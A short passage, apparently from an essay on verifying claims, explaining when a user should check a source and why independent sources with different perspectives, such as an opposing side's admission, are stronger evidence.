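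For a recipe or a grammar question, $p$ and $L$ are usually small enough that the user can skip the check. She has more reason to check when somebody would profit from a particular answer and few people could have observed the facts. Looking for the person who inspected the bridge or entered the village is then more useful than counting articles.

A second source helps most if it reached its own decision and has a different perspective, the two kinds of independence that *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) distinguishes. If one side in a war claims to have captured a village, an admission from the other side that it lost the village is stronger evidence than ten more reports from the side making the claim. A user who finds no original observation can still believe that somebody has published the claim, and can say who published it if she passes it on.
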